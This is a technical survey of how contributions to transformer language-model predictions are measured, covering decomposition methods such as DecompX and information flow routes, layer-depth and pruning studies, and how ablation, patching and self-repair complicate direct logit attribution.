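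Unlike rollout, both methods carry a separate vector for each word through all the layers, so if a head reads only the first coordinate, only the words that contributed to that coordinate get credit. Modarressi and colleagues tested this separately and found that carrying vectors worked better than multiplying matrices of shares, even without feed-forward blocks and biases.

The full version of DecompX beat ALTI and the gradient methods on all four classification datasets. In one sentiment test, the highest-ranked tokens were masked at a range of proportions. BERT's average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX's ranking, 57.7% with ALTI's and 64.5% with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input. Part of the lead over ALTI comes from continuing the decomposition through the classifier to the score of one class, while ALTI ranks tokens without reference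 to any class. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks did.

Oh and Schuler used their decomposition to study which context words most affect a language model's predictions. They subtracted one context word's contribution from all the final logits and measured how much the log probability of the next word fell. For each of 162,882 words predicted by a small OPT model, they took the context word with the largest effect and looked for properties that explained the effect's size. The best predictor was how often the two words occur together in other texts, as with "wedding" and "groom". Whether the words were grammatically linked added less, and whether they referred to the same thing added very little.

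In the grammar tests, important words matched grammatical relations 56% of the time, compared with 29% for random choices, but mainly in relations such as adjective and noun, whose members often occur together anyway. Verbs and their direct objects were an exception, matching 70% of the time despite a weaker association. So the important words can match the grammar even when the model relies largely on familiar word pairs. Minimal pairs such as "has" and "have" reduce this problem because both forms have similar associations. But as with the terms of BERT's output, subtracting a word's part is not the same as rerunning the model without that word, and here the result also depends on the tangents.

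### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces the routes by which information reached the final vector, instead of giving each input token a score. It treats the forward pass as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one position, after an attention block or a whole layer. The edges into a node are the vectors that add up to it: the previous state, the feed-forward output, and each attention head's contribution from each position.

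The algorithm starts at the final vector and works backward. At each node it computes the ALTI weight of every incoming vector, keeps those with weights above a threshold such as 0.03, and repeats the procedure at the nodes they came from. It treats a feed-forward block as an edge between two states of the same position, so it doesn't have to decompose the block. This avoids linearization, but the method can't be used to measure how much a given word contributed through the block.

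The routes in GPT-2 Small for the "Mary" and "John" sentences consisted mostly of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included heads that are active in almost every sentence, some of which attend to the previous token. These general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

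Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the comparison sentence. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a range of years such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a larger number. An earlier study used "01" as the starting year in its comparison. The important heads hardly changed with "01", because the model still has to pick a larger number, but they became less important with "00". This is a fair warning, but subtracting one set of routes from another also requires choosing a comparison.

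Because the method needs no matched pairs, it works on ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita applied it to 1,000 web sentences and found that the pattern of important components in Llama 2 7B depends strongly on whether a token begins a word or continues one. The pattern was distinctive enough to indicate the part of speech for function words such as prepositions, but much less distinctive for nouns and verbs.

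The weights in this graph measure closeness to the next state, not an effect on a token's logit, so the routes are the same whether we ask why the model chose "are" over "is" or why it chose a verb at all. *The Same But Different* (2024) uses this method, path patching and logit attribution to compare how language models process different languages. It reports that this method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

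### More recent methods

Another approach splits every activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, and uses rules to pass both parts through each operation. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends this approach, first developed for LSTMs, to Transformers. The source can be a component as well as a word, so the same rules can trace a circuit.

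*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit and distributes it backward. At a linear layer, each input gets credit in proportion to what it added, and at an activation function, the credit passes through unchanged. Apart from biases, these two rules give the same split as DecompX's line through the origin. Arras and colleagues note that ALTI-Logit is the only decomposition method in their comparison that stops at the feed-forward blocks. They extended ALTI-Logit to the Llama models but not to BERT, where post-norm would have required a substantial redesign.

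AttnLRP, a 2024 variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, doesn't freeze the attention weights. When a head multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP assigns half of the credit to each and passes the weight's half back to the queries and keys. The second "John" can then get credit for directing attention to "Mary". The equal split is a convention, and the rule for the softmax doesn't preserve the total credit.

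*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) linearizes entire open-weight models such as Llama 3.2 3B. These models' feed-forward blocks multiply two branches together, one of which acts as a gate. The method treats the gate's value as a constant when it computes derivatives, which leaves a linear path through the other branch. For a given text, the resulting matrix reproduces the model's final vector almost exactly from the input embeddings. But freezing the gate has the same problem as freezing an attention weight, because a word that affects the output only by changing the gate's value gets no credit for that effect.

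## How contributions vary with depth in large language models

Large language models have dozens of layers, sometimes more than a hundred, and researchers have recently measured how much each one adds to the residual stream. Later layers usually add less relative to what is already there, though part of this decline comes from how the measures work. Researchers disagree about whether models use more of their layers on harder problems.

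### The size and direction of layer updates

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts took two measurements at every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. One is the relative size of the layer update:

|a^l + m^l| / |x^(l−1)|

The other is the cosine between the update and x^(l−1), the stream the layer reads. They also measured the attention and feed-forward blocks separately, comparing each block's output with its input. The texts were ten examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

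Both layers of the toy model add (1, 2), but the first adds it to (1, 0) and the second to (2, 2). The contribution's size relative to the layer's input therefore falls from 2.24 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 2, while its cosine with the input rises from 0.45 to 0.95.

In Llama 3.1 70B, relative size stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until about the depth where relative size fell, and positive after that.

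Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and a cosine of zero as writing something new. They acknowledge that a layer may do several of these at once, and then the cosine doesn't reveal the new content. Strengthening is also an odd way to refine a prediction, because an update that points exactly along the stream changes only its length, which the final normalization removes.

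The pattern does not hold in every model. In the Qwen 3 models, later layers kept more of their relative size, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

### Skipping layers

To find out which layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time skipping one layer s so that the stream passed it unchanged. Write Δ_l for the normal update of a later layer l and Δ̄_l for its update when layer s is missing. The effect on layer l is

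|Δ_l − Δ̄_l| / |Δ_l|

They took the maximum over positions and prompts because a model may need some late layers only rarely. In the toy model, skipping layer 1 makes both layer 2 blocks output zeros, so the effect is 1.

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates of later layers considerably, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position. (The abstract says that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on output predictions, but this is true only for later positions.) If skipping a late layer hardly changes the updates of the layers after it, most of that layer's effect on the current prediction must be direct.

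To test how a layer affects later positions, Csordás and colleagues skipped it only up to a randomly chosen token and measured what changed after that token. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect there, except for a few layers near the top. Logit lens readings also started to resemble the final prediction around the middle of the network. They conclude that the second half mostly refines next-token probabilities and computes little that later positions reuse.

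### Effective depth

If late layers only refine, harder problems might still push the real work further into the network. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect E_l on later positions:

Σ_l l E_l / Σ_l E_l

The score didn't rise for harder competition math problems or for factual questions with more steps, in a test with 20 examples at each level of difficulty.

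*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where the cosine between updates and the stream turns from negative to positive, the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' effective depth as a fraction of all layers. HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding, and AIME is a high-school math competition.

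| Model | Layers | Cosine, HellaSwag | Cosine, GSM8K | Cosine, AIME | Lens divergence, GSM8K | Lens overlap, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction is roughly the same for all sizes and tasks, so a deeper model has more layers that only refine. The cosine measure differs between tasks but does not increase with difficulty. AIME is much harder than GSM8K but gets lower values. Versions of the models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth. For the 32B model on GSM8K, the cosine measure was 0.67 in the reasoning version and 0.73 in the other two. The reasoning versions probably reason better because they write more text, not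 because they do deeper computation on each token.

The amount of unused depth depends heavily on the definition. On GSM8K, 25% to 31% of the layers in the three larger models come after the transition if it is located by the cosine measure, but only 4% or 5% if it is located by lens overlap. Hu and colleagues say that the measures are somewhat unstable, and one value is clearly wrong: by lens divergence, the 1.5B reasoning model has an effective depth of 0.07 on GSM8K, compared with 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tasks.

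### A more controlled test of difficulty

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different conclusion. Their task uses short family stories, such as "Anna has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Clara. Therefore, Clara is Anna's". The answer is always a single token, and difficulty is the number of relationships the model must combine, from two to ten. They tested pretrained GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models, with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories per difficulty level.

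In most of the smaller models, logit lens accuracy started to rise at the same layer for every story length. In the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This suggests that these models need more layers for longer chains of relationships.

But lens readings can differ between two stories even when the model uses the same layers for both. Suppose a wrong answer starts 4 logits ahead of the right one, and each layer narrows the gap by 1 logit in an easy story and by 0.5 in a hard one. The two answers are then tied after four layers in the easy story and after eight in the hard one.

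Curth and colleagues also used patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They changed one relationship word, ran the model on the new story, and restored the original residual stream at one position and layer. If the original prediction came back, that position held the relevant information at that layer. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last position earlier, but this second result did not hold in stories with a wider variety of relationships. The samples were small, with at most 30 stories per setting.

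The three studies largely agree on the geometry. Curth and colleagues repeated the size and cosine measurements and found that in most pretrained models, with Phi-1 the main exception, later layers add relatively less and their updates align more closely with the residual stream. These measurements differed only slightly between short and long stories, and the differences were not consistent across model families. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect of difficulty because they compared loosely matched tasks and averaged over many tokens.

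Transformers can learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary pretraining seems to produce this only weakly. After Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, the models reached the right answer later in the network for harder stories, but they also lost their general language ability. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, most models kept that ability, but the lens showed little difference between easy and hard stories. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps of a calculation.

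### Three phases or four

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the network into three phases, using the tuned lens. They trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each lens matrix has the form I + A_l, and they kept the k directions to which A_l responds most strongly. They then compared these sets of directions in neighboring layers:

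similarity = (1/k) Σ_r cos θ_r

Here the θ_r are the principal angles between the two sets. The similarity is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. It rises in the early layers, stays nearly level through the middle, and falls near the end.

Lad and colleagues had proposed four stages in 2024, which Curth and colleagues summarize. In detokenization, the model combines tokens into meaningful units. Feature engineering builds up features, prediction ensembling turns them into candidate next tokens, and residual sharpening suppresses irrelevant features. Lombardo and colleagues don't make the comparison, but the stages match their phases roughly as follows:

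| Phase | Average share of layers | How often the logit lens puts the final token first | Closest stages of Lad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | about 1% | detokenization |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | 3% to 10% | feature engineering, prediction ensembling |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | 30% to 50% | residual sharpening |

The accounts differ most on when candidate tokens appear. Lad and colleagues place this in the third stage. Using the trained lens, Lombardo and colleagues recovered the final token at about 20% of positions near the start of the network and 35% by the end of the first phase. The lens may explain part of this early recovery, because it learns what usually follows from a given state and can use that to predict the token even if the model hasn't yet computed a candidate.

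Updates were nearly perpendicular to the stream throughout. The cosines were smallest in the middle phase in seven of the eight models and largest in the last phase in all eight. These cosines are absolute values, so they can't show the change from erasing to strengthening that Csordás and colleagues found. The updates grew longer with depth, by a factor of up to 10 in the last phase, which fits the increase in relative size that Csordás and colleagues saw in the last few layers.

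Most of the extra layers in deeper models went to the middle phase. Each additional layer lengthened that phase by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo 2. Lombardo and colleagues infer that extra depth mainly helps models choose between candidates, but they note that their evidence is correlational. They also partly assume the number of phases, since they look for exactly one boundary in each half of the network.

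Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models, the final layers lowered the total probability of the family words and spread the prediction over more tokens. Neither "sharpening" nor "convergence" describes this change, which they suggest may improve calibration.

### Neighboring layers that oppose each other

The negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B show that layers remove some of what is in the stream, but they don't identify which layer wrote it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates of every pair of layers directly. It averages the cosines over about 100,000 WikiText tokens, which include several languages and code.

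In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Most adjacent pairs with this pattern had cosines between −0.3 and −0.15, and the lowest was −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute its absence in GPT-2 and the Phi models to dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some outputs to zero.

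Two null models give a baseline for judging how unusual such cosines are. The first uses random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between two such vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below the mean. Real updates are concentrated in certain directions, so the second null model draws each layer's update independently from that layer's actual outputs. Under this model, a typical case of opposition is still about three standard deviations below the mean. Neither comparison establishes a cause, because adjacent layers are never independent, since the later one reads a stream that contains the earlier one's output.

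The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through, began to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. It developed similarly in two OLMo 2 models.

The number of corrections also varies by token. Across tokens and layers, the cosines cluster around −0.2 and, less often, around +0.1, so Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction wherever two adjacent layers had a cosine below −0.1. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections out of a possible 31, and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, and the marker at the start of the text had none. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens whose meaning depends more on context need more correction.

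Most of the opposition comes from feed-forward blocks, whose outputs tend to point against those of both the previous feed-forward block and the attention block just before them. The outputs of attention blocks tend to point in similar directions to one another.

To test whether a layer's update depends directly on the previous layer's, Patrawala and colleagues changed the input of layer i + 1. They replaced layer i's update, c, with (1 + α)c, for values of α from −1 to 1, and measured the cosine between c and the new update of layer i + 1. The opposition grew almost in proportion to α, so the next layer's output does depend on the size of the previous layer's update. When they removed c (α = −1), the cosine became positive in some layers, which resembles the self-repair seen after ablation.

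Patrawala and colleagues also examined which parts of c the next layer removes. For a small change δ in its input, a layer's update changes by about Jδ, where J is the layer's matrix of derivatives. They averaged J with its transpose, which gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number λ. If layer i adds one unit in such a direction, layer i + 1 adds λ units in the same direction, leaving 1 + λ, so a λ of −1 means complete removal.

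The analysis covered the 50 directions that contributed most to c, in 50 cases with correction and 50 without. With correction, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer completely reversed some directions and reinforced others. Without correction, the values clustered around 0. These 50 directions account for slightly more than 15% of the squared length of c, so the result describes a small part of the update.

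Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit the context. They didn't test this idea. About 3,000 of the 4,096 values of λ were negative, which suggests that each layer may instead counteract most directions, regardless of what wrote them. The next layer would then stand out because later layers can't counteract content that has already been fully removed.

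### Effects on additive scores

Partial reversal doesn't make the sum over components wrong, but it changes what one term can tell us. Suppose layer i writes c and the next layer writes −ρc + d, with d perpendicular to c. If v is the fixed vector behind an additive score (e/|e|² or an unembedding vector), the two layers score

v · c and −ρ (v · c) + v · d

Layer i's score includes everything it wrote, even though the next layer removes a fraction ρ of it. The removal counts as a negative contribution from the next layer, which may hide the value of what that layer added. For example, if one layer writes (5, 0) and the next writes (−1, 4.9), the cosine between their outputs is −0.2. For a token with the unembedding vector (1, 0), the layers score 5 and −1, for a total of 4.

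An average cosine of −0.2 can also be consistent with a much larger reversal in some directions. If two updates have the same length and the second completely removes one part of the first while leaving the rest unchanged, a cosine of −0.2 means the removed part is √0.2, or about 45%, as long as the whole update. A token whose unembedding vector lies along that part would get a large positive score from one layer and an equally large negative score from the next. Ranking layers by the absolute size of their scores would put both near the top, even though their contributions to that token's logit cancel.

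Adding the scores of adjacent layers gives their net contribution but doesn't show which layer produced the part that remains after any cancellation. Computing the cosine between neighboring updates is a useful check before interpreting a large score from either one.

The same effect explains some of the negative cosines with the stream. The stream is a sum of earlier updates, so a layer's cosine with the stream is a weighted sum of its cosines with those updates, where each weight is the update's length divided by the stream's length. If the previous update is 0.3 times as long as the stream and the layer's cosine with that update is −0.2, the update contributes −0.06 to the layer's cosine with the stream.

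### Block Influence and layer pruning

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, used geometry to decide which layers to delete. Their Block Influence is the score that gave the toy model's two identical layer updates 0.29 and 0.01, averaged over tokens:

BI_l = 1 − average of cos(x^(l−1), x^l)

Men and colleagues computed a score for each layer on a set of books, deleted the lowest-scoring layers, and tested the shortened models on 13 benchmarks without further training.

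Removing 27% of Llama 2 7B lowered its average score from 47.8 to 41.2, so the model kept 86% of its performance. The best competing method kept 80%. Llama 2 13B kept 92% with about a quarter removed. Layers in the middle and later parts of the network were usually the easiest to remove, except the last. Deleting the last layer from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 7.6 to 13.4. Almost all the damage came from its feed-forward block, since deleting only its attention block gave a perplexity of 7.65.

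The averages make the pruned models look better than they are. On two of the benchmarks, the full 7B model was already at chance, so pruning could hardly lower its score. On XSum, where the model writes summaries, pruning reduced the score from 19.4 to 0.7. Removing 27% of a compressed version of the same model left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at about 43% but raised perplexity from 8 to 41. Men and colleagues acknowledge that pruning hurts generated text more than multiple-choice answers and suggest that errors accumulate as the model writes.

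In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between this score and the accuracy lost by removing a layer. Across ten datasets, the correlation strength was 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. These figures exclude the first and last two layers, whose importance is easy to detect. Layer 16 of OLMo had a low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%. A layer's small change can matter this much if later layers amplify it.

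They found that the score misjudges 93.8% of cases. This is less damning than it sounds, because only an exact match counts as correct, and a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. By their stricter definition of a serious error, the score misjudged 53.6% of cases.

A layer's importance also depends on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a math dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the data and objective used to measure it as well as on the model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes evidence from Kim and colleagues that the layers identified as redundant in Llama and Qwen models change substantially with the objective. *SimDiff* (2026) combines cosine similarity with a measure of update size, which can also detect large updates parallel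 to the residual stream.

### Growth in vector length

Scores can rise or fall with depth even if every layer does the same amount of work. Ignore the embedding and suppose that each of 80 layers writes a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The stream after l layers then has length √l, which gives these scores:

| Layer | Relative size of its update | Block Influence | Importance score in the final vector |
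|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.293 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.051 | 0.0125 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.0125 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.0125 |

Layer 80 supplies exactly as much of the final vector as layer 2, even though its Block Influence score is near zero. The final normalization divides all the updates by the same number, so adding an update to a residual stream with a larger norm doesn't reduce the update's direct contribution to a logit.

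If updates grow longer with depth, the importance score has the opposite bias. When updates are perpendicular to one another, each one's score is its squared length divided by |e|², so a late update that is 10 times as long as an early one scores 100 times as high, even if it contains no more information. If each of 32 layers instead lengthens the stream by 10% without turning it, every layer has a relative size of 0.1, but the last one's importance score is 19 times the first one's. The sharp growth that Lombardo and colleagues found in the last phase would therefore give late layers high scores even if their updates were no better aligned with the final vector than those of early layers.

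Untrained pre-norm models behave much like the 80-layer example. Men and colleagues cite a result of Xiong and colleagues that bounds the expected squared length of the stream after L layers of a newly initialized model with d-dimensional vectors:

(1 + L/2) d ≤ average of |x^L|² ≤ (1 + 3L/2) d

The stream's length therefore grows roughly as √L. The blocks' outputs don't grow with it, because each block reads a normalized copy of the stream. Men and colleagues conclude that deep layers have similar inputs and outputs, and that removing them may do little harm. Csordás and colleagues add that training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay discourages this.

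According to the "curse of depth" explanation, pre-norm makes late layers less useful because the stream has grown so long. This also affects training. After normalization, a change of a given size in a longer stream changes the block's input less, so the derivative J_l shrinks and the derivative of the whole block, I + J_l, approaches I. A late block then responds only weakly to differences in earlier layers' outputs.

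The stream's growth in length probably explains much of the gradual decline in relative size, but it doesn't easily explain the sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. In the 80-layer example, relative size falls only from 0.16 to 0.15 between layers 40 and 45, and no cosine changes sign. But the change in direction could speed up the growth. An update a tenth as long as the stream lengthens it by 0.5% if the two are perpendicular, but by 3.4% if their cosine is 0.3. Faster growth makes every later update smaller by comparison.

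## When a direct contribution differs from a causal effect

A component's term in the final sum measures what it wrote to the residual stream, but not how the prediction would change without it. Later components read the same stream, so their outputs may also change if the component is removed. They may also have already been canceling its output.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) borrows three definitions from causal inference. Suppose we change one component's output and measure how a number such as A's lead over B changes.

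- The total effect is the change in that number when all later components recompute their outputs.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component itself keeps its original output, but the later ones write what they would have written after the change.

We can see how these can differ by adding a third attention block to the toy model that turns (p, q) into (−q, −q), again without normalization. It reads (3, 4) and writes (−4, −4), so the final vector becomes (−1, 0) and B leads by 1. Without m^2 = (2, 2), the new block would read (1, 2) and write (−2, −2). Half of its original output is therefore a response to m^2 and cancels it exactly.

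| Run | m^2 | a^3 | Final vector | A's lead | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (2, 2) | (−4, −4) | (−1, 0) | −1 | |
| Remove m^2, hold a^3 fixed | (0, 0) | (−4, −4) | (−3, −2) | −2 | direct: −1 |
| Keep m^2, change a^3 | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | (1, 2) | 0 | indirect: +1 |
| Remove m^2, recompute a^3 | (0, 0) | (−2, −2) | (−1, 0) | −1 | total: 0 |

Direct logit attribution gives m^2 a contribution of 1 to A's lead, but deleting m^2 does not change that lead. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the lead is a sum over component outputs. If a final normalization recomputed its divisor after the deletion, the two effects usually would not add up exactly to the total.

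Direct attribution can also miss a component that matters. In the original two-layer toy model, the first attention block contributes 0 to A's logit. Without that block, both feed-forward neurons stay at zero and A's logit falls from 3 to 1, so the block's whole effect is indirect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in a language model often have large total effects but almost no direct ones. A component at an earlier token position can't directly affect the prediction, because its output reaches the final position only through later attention heads.

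### Ablation and patching

Researchers estimate total effects by replacing a component's output and rerunning the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

Activation patching usually takes the replacement from a prompt chosen for comparison. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, pair a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country with one that gives Beijing. For a component n and a measured output L, the effect is

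L(first prompt, with n's output taken from the second) − L(first prompt)

The effect of patching a component depends on the pair of prompts. If the prompts differ only in the city they mention, a component that promotes country names in general may write the same vector for both, and patching it would then have no effect.

Path patching changes only what selected later components read. Patching the path from a head straight to the logits estimates the head's direct effect, and patching the path from one head to another estimates part of the first head's indirect effect.

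The choice of replacement can considerably change the measured effect. For the toy model's two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first attention block writes (0, 1) and (0, 0) respectively. On the first input, zero ablation of this block lowers A's logit by 2. Mean ablation lowers it by only 1, because it substitutes the average output, (0, 0.5), which the block writes for neither input.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) warn that ablating a component does not really remove it, because ablation shifts the model's activations away from their usual range. Performance may then drop because later components handle the unusual values badly, even if they never needed the information in the ablated component's original output.

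*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that zero-ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct contribution to that logit was positive. Pythia-160M computes attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so no later block could respond to the ablation, and only the final normalization's divisor could have caused the rise. For another head in the same layer, the divisor shrank on 100% of the tokens tested under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation.

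Resampling uses outputs that the component really produces, but a single replacement can give a misleading estimate of the component's effect. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied substantially across 15 replacement prompts. A real output can also be combined with others it would not normally occur with. For example, a head's output for a recipe may never occur together with the other heads' outputs for a biography.

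### A head whose output is erased

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a trained head that resembles m^2 in the extended toy model. They studied GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To track how much of a head's output b remains in a later state a of the stream, they used the projection ratio:

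(a · b)/|b|²

The importance score uses the same dot product but divides it by the squared length of the whole vector.

Across 300 texts, the median ratio for head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero) rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there until the end of layer 1. After layer 2's attention block, it was 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2's output, together removing a median of about 91% of it.

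Two components can write opposite vectors without one responding to the other, so Janiak and colleagues tested for a causal link. They subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after the block then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure in that layer depends on head 0.2's output.

They also compared head 0.2's direct attribution with that of the six heads, using the logit difference between the model's top two candidates at every position of 30 texts. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2, which corresponds to (−2, −2) in the toy model. The two attributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted line implies that the six heads cancel about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution on average.

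Next they built four prompts on which head 0.2 looks important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct attribution assigns head 0.2 a contribution toward "bottom". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads, one for each prompt.

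This shows that the cupboard sentence is not why head 0.2 favors "bottom". It doesn't by itself show erasure, since a head that promoted "bottom" on every text would give the same result even if nothing counteracted it. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios. Janiak and colleagues also chose the four tokens because they align with the head's output, and they studied one head in one small model, so we can't tell from this case how common such errors are. The adjacent-layer corrections that Patrawala and colleagues measured suggest that partial reversal is widespread, but it is usually much weaker than in this case.

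Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because a head's constant preference for certain tokens tends to average out. They also recommend checking direct attribution with activation patching.

### Compensation after ablation

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They expected ablating a layer to reduce the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation can also disrupt later computations. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

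To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention block greatly increased the contribution of layer 20's attention block, while the contributions of other attention blocks hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Several feed-forward blocks that normally lowered the top token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two kinds of change together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

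Wang and colleagues saw similar backup behavior in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused it, since dropout trains a network to work with parts missing. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several model families. It defines

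self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct contribution was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

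Part of this comes from the smaller divisor. If no later block responds, and σ and σ′ are the final normalization's divisors before and after ablation, then

change in the logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss. If the head instead contributes 0.5 to a logit difference of 2, the difference changes by 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47, and the change in the divisor makes up for almost none of the loss. This kind of self-repair may therefore matter much less when we measure logit differences instead of single logits.

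The paper estimates that the divisor makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and describes the figure as a rough indication. (Elsewhere it gives about 30% as the divisor's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

### Erasure, backup and copy suppression

A large self-repair score does not prove that another component has taken over. In the extended toy model, removing m^2 lowers the direct contribution by 1 but leaves A's lead unchanged, so the self-repair is 1. The lead is unchanged because the third attention block stops canceling m^2's output, not because it replaces that output.

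*Explorations of Self-Repair* calls this anti-erasure and found it in individual neurons of the last feed-forward block. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the block, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. This neuron differed between prompts. Many others changed slightly in both directions, so a few neurons explain only part of the self-repair.

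We can distinguish erasure from backup by the later component's contribution before the ablation. If its contribution was strongly negative and moved toward zero after the ablation, the component had been erasing. If its contribution was near zero and became positive, the component was acting as a backup.

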